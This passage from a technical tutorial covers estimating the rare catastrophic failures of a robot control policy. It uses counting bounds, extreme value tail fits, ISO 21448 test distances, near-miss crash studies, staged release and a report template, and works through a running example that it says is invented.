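| Tail fit, estimate with rings added | 3,950 episodes | 2.5 | 92% |
| Tail fit, 95% lower limit | 1,400 episodes | 7.1 | 99.9% |
| Counting, 95% lower limit | 668 episodes | 15 | Over 99.9% |

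The tail fit gives an estimated 41% chance of losing a robot, yet the failure count is still consistent with an average of 15 losses. The two figures are compatible because 15 is an upper bound. After N test episodes without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper bound on expected failures in m deployed episodes at 3m/N. Here the deployment is five times as long as the test, so the bound is 15.

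Keeping the chance of any loss low requires a return period much longer than the deployment. For a 5% chance over 10,000 episodes, the return period would have to be about 195,000 episodes. Proving this by counting would take about 584,000 test episodes without a loss, 58 times as many episodes as the deployment itself.

This assumes that every deployed episode has a new layout, as in the test. Suppose instead that 5,000 owners each run a robot on one fixed floor. On average, one of those floors would have a ring of radiation patches, and its owner would lose a robot in every episode, while the other owners would lose none to rings. The average loss rate would be the same, but it would not describe any individual owner's risk.

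### Setting an acceptable rate

An acceptable rate depends on the harm per event and the scale of use:

acceptable probability per episode = acceptable harm per year ÷ (harm per event × episodes per year)

Suppose a robot costs $20,000 and the owner can afford to lose $100,000 in robots a year. That is five robots in a year's 182,500 episodes, or one per 36,500 episodes. With the rings included, the policy would destroy about 46 robots a year, so the owner can reject it without considering the error bars.

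The same policy can be acceptable for one robot and unacceptable for a fleet. If the owner had 100 robots and could still lose only five a year, the limit would be one loss in 3.65 million episodes. A company's budget for lost equipment may grow with its fleet, because each robot earns money, but the number of injuries the public will tolerate probably doesn't grow that way.

Limits on harm to people can be too low to verify by counting failures. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) reports that civil aviation requires failure conditions classed as catastrophic to occur less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from failure-free operation alone would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

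### From an acceptable rate to a test distance

Carmakers have long turned acceptable rates into tests. Their main guide for automated driving is ISO 21448, an international standard released in 2022. It covers harm a vehicle causes while working as specified, for example by braking for an obstacle that isn't there. A separate standard covers malfunctions.

ISO 21448 calls the limit on risk an acceptance criterion and suggests several principles for choosing one. A new system might have to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, or prevent more harm than it causes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises the aim as a residual risk no greater than a competent human driver's.

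The next step is to convert the criterion into a validation target, such as a distance to drive. If A is the highest acceptable rate of events per kilometre and α is the permitted chance of passing a system that is worse than that, then:

test distance = −ln(α) ÷ A

The vehicle must cover this distance without an event. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the distance is 3/A, which is the rule of three with kilometres in place of episodes.

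Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. The hazardous behaviour is needless braking, which must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers cause one such collision every 2 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that the car meets this requirement, it must drive 6 million kilometres with no needless braking. If it brakes needlessly even once, it fails, and the carmaker can't simply extend the test.

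The standard does not set a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues put the confidence level in its example at 67% and calculate that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. That factor corresponds to a starting confidence of 63%, the level provided by a clean test exactly one return period long. From 67%, the factor would be 4.2. At either starting level, a system that only just fails the criterion would have about one chance in three of passing the test.

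Most unnecessary braking does no harm, so the standard allows a shorter test. It multiplies the rate of the behaviour by three probabilities: that the situation is dangerous, that nobody can avoid the consequences, and that they are severe. Suppose another car is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver fails to stop in 5% of those, and every collision counts as severe. Only one braking event in 200 then causes harm, so the car may brake unnecessarily 200 times as often, and the required test distance falls from 6 million to 30,000 kilometres.

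That reduction is only as reliable as the three probabilities. Putze and colleagues object that the standard's example treats them as known from field data, when they may depend on the system under test. For example, an automated car that works only in traffic jams will be close to another vehicle far more often than average. They also point out that several hazardous behaviours can lead to the same harm, so their rates need to be added together. The owner in the running example would fail to do this if they compared the acceptable rate with the rate for ordinary layouts alone, leaving out the rings.

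Even with such reductions, the distances for highly automated vehicles can be impractical. This is why carmakers and researchers have looked to near misses.

### Estimating crashes from near misses

Older methods assumed a fixed ratio between near misses and crashes. Extreme value models instead estimate the chance of a crash from how the near misses vary, without crash records. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, these models assume that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed.

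Researchers estimate crash probabilities with the tail fit described earlier, using a margin as the severity score and a crash as the level to reach. They add up these probabilities over the observation period and scale the total to a year.

Early comparisons with crash records gave mixed results. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* reports that Songchitruksa and Tarko's early study of traffic video was promising, but that a later study of motorway lane changes had relatively high prediction errors. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, found that estimates from a 250,000-kilometre field test were reasonable compared with statistics on rear-end collisions.

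*Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) shows how far the estimates can miss. It used three or four hours of video from each of three intersections in Surrey, Canada. The margin was the time between one vehicle leaving a point and the next one reaching it. Besides two existing ways of choosing the threshold, the study tested models that estimate the threshold together with the tail. The best-fitting one describes ordinary near misses with a lognormal distribution. The rear-end crashes per year were:

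| Intersection | Recorded | Threshold from plots | Threshold from quantile regression | Lognormal model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 Ave and 128 St | 4.7 | 24 | 44 | 5.3 (0 to 52) |
| 72 Ave and 132 St | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 0.0 (0 to 2.1) |
| Fraser Hwy and 168 St | 3.3 | 357 | 199 | 3.5 (0 to 38) |

At the third intersection, the usual threshold plots led to an estimate more than 100 times too high. The lognormal model came close at all three intersections, but its intervals are too wide to be much help in deciding whether an intersection is safe. A good fit did not guarantee a good forecast. The model with the second-best fit estimated 131 crashes a year at the third intersection, while a model with a much worse fit estimated 3.7.

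The estimates are unstable partly because every reported shape parameter was negative, which gives each tail an upper limit. The estimates then depend on whether that limit falls just short of a crash or just beyond it. At the second intersection, the lognormal model's average parameters put the limit about a quarter of a second short, which makes crashes impossible, although one happened there in three years. Small measurement errors therefore matter, and *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* warns that a camera or laser system can do well on standard detection tests and still track vehicles too unsteadily for near-miss analysis.

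Simulated traffic is closer to the reinforcement learning case. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, ran five one-hour simulations of each of five intersections in Leeds, England. They used two kinds of simulated driver, one following simple rules and one trained on recordings of real traffic. They compared the crash estimates with police records, which showed between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes a year at each intersection.

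For the trained drivers, Liu and colleagues fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results. All five averages fell within the 95% intervals for the recorded rates. When they pooled the five hours into one fit, the estimates were too low at two intersections. At one of these, the pooled estimate was 0.01 crashes a year and the average of the separate fits was 1.79, so one or two of the five hours probably accounted for almost all of that average. The intervals are also wide, since three crashes in three years are consistent with any rate from 0.2 to 2.9 a year.

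Every estimate made with the rule-following drivers was either zero or invalid. Previous studies obtained usable results from such drivers only after adjusting them to traffic at the same intersections.

The trained drivers also crashed in the simulation, and counting those crashes gave by far the worst forecasts. The count implied 47,304 crashes a year at an intersection that actually had 2.67, and none at some of the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training recordings contained plenty of near misses but hardly any crashes, so the drivers learned realistic behaviour only up to the point of collision. Counting is usually better than extrapolating, but when a simulator is realistic for near misses and not for disasters, an evaluator may get better forecasts by extrapolating from the near misses.

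Many published estimates have no such check. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) applied an extreme value model to 20-second recordings from Waymo's automated cars. The public data leaves out exact locations and dates, so they had no crash record to compare with their results.

### Why field testing remains necessary

In June 2025, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance a vehicle must drive in field tests, including sequential tests, simulation, importance sampling and extreme value analysis. They concluded that none can fully replace field testing. Each is incomplete as a method, relies on assumptions that are hard to verify, or has other substantial weaknesses.

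They rate extreme value analysis as very promising. In the studies they reviewed, it needed much less driving than a test that counts events, and its results agreed with traffic statistics. It also shows engineers how close the system comes to failing. For these reasons, they list it among the approaches most worth further research.

The reviewers' reservations concern validity. Estimates depend heavily on the choice of margin, and nobody has established rules for choosing one. They are also sensitive to other choices in the analysis, and the Surrey results show how much the threshold can matter. Analysts have to check case by case whether the data meet the mathematical conditions for a tail fit. Some versions also need data from inside the system, which a supplier may not share. The reviewers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement.

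### When the evidence falls short

To show by counting that the policy loses at most one robot in 36,500 episodes, the owner would need about 109,000 episodes without a failure. That is feasible in a simulator, but one physical robot would take about 220 days. If the test is impractical, or the policy isn't good enough to pass it, the owner can still reduce the risk by limiting how the robot is used.

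Inspecting every floor for rings before the robot starts would bring the estimated return period back to 18,800 episodes, or 9.7 losses a year. Also halving the robot's hours would reduce losses to 4.9 a year, just within the limit of five. But if the return period were 1,400 episodes, the lower limit of the tail fit, the owner would still lose 65 robots a year even with both restrictions. The restrictions make the policy acceptable on the best estimate, but the evidence is too weak to guarantee that losses would stay within the limit.

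Monitoring can show early whether the estimate was wrong. ISO 21448 requires carmakers to define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, which can include checking the risk estimate made at release. Åsljung's *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* uses a fictional development project to compare counting actual events with fitting an extreme value model to near misses from vehicles in use. The model significantly reduced the risk exposure from releasing an unsafe function.

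The running example shows why near misses give an earlier warning. In 10,000 episodes on floors without rings, the fit predicts 18.5 costs above 200 and 0.53 destroyed robots. Suppose the true rates are twice as high, and the owner sets each alarm to go off by mistake no more than 5% of the time. An alarm based on costs above 200 would sound at 27 of them and have a 96% chance of detecting the problem. An alarm based on destroyed robots would sound at three and have a 9% chance. Near misses do not warn of a failure mode like the rings, which has no milder version.

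A staged release limits the damage while evidence accumulates. Suppose the owner wants no more than 0.3 expected losses per stage, even if the true loss rate is as high as the counting bound. After N clean episodes the bound is 3/N, so the next stage can have N/10 episodes, or 200 after the original test. If no robot is lost, the total grows by 10% per stage and reaches 20,000 clean episodes after 25 stages, or about 36 days of running. This treats simulated episodes as equivalent to real ones. If the real floors are different, the owner has to start from a much smaller N.

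During the early stages, a person could watch the robot and pull it out of a patch after 300 steps of exposure. With the rings included, that would happen about once in 1,600 episodes, or every three days. Each rescue would provide evidence about severe episodes without losing a robot.

### A reporting template

A short report lets the owner see which claims depend on which assumptions. The report below covers the running example before any restrictions on use. Most of its figures come from earlier calculations. For the CVaR, we assume that the 100 costs just below the threshold average 48. The check and replay results are invented, like the rest of the example.

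| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Policy | Frozen, with actions chosen as on the deployed robot |
| Conditions | Simulated floors, a fresh random layout for each episode, 1,000 steps, no early endings |
| Severity score | Steps of radiation exposure per episode; catastrophic above 500, set before the test |
| Episodes | 2,000, independent, and not used to choose the policy |
| Mean cost | 12 (budget 25) |
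| CVaR at 0.1 | 73 |
| Counting bound | No failures; probability at most 0.0015, return period at least 668 episodes (95% confidence) |
| Threshold | 60, fixed before the test, with 100 excesses |
| Shape | 0.2 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.44) |
| Return period from the tail fit | 18,800 episodes; lower limit 1,400 (95% confidence) |
| Checks passed | Costs above 100: 33 seen, 31 expected. Above 200: 4 seen, 3.7 expected. A fit to half the episodes predicted 1.9 costs above 200 in the other half, which had 2 |
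| Not checked | Real floors; the shape of the tail between 300 and 500 |
| Failure modes seen in the test | Robot stuck between two patches, in all 20 of the worst episodes |
| Failure modes found by guided search | Ring of patches around the start, in 1 of 5,000 layouts, with a cost of 800 |
| Return period with rings added | 3,950 episodes; lower limit about 1,100 |
| Expected losses in 10,000 episodes | 2.5; up to 9 by the tail fit with rings, up to 15 by counting |
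| Acceptable rate | One loss in 36,500 episodes |
| Decision | Do not deploy without restrictions |

An owner who distrusts the tail model can ignore its rows and use the counting bound. If the owner retrains the policy to escape from rings, every measured result in the table needs replacing.
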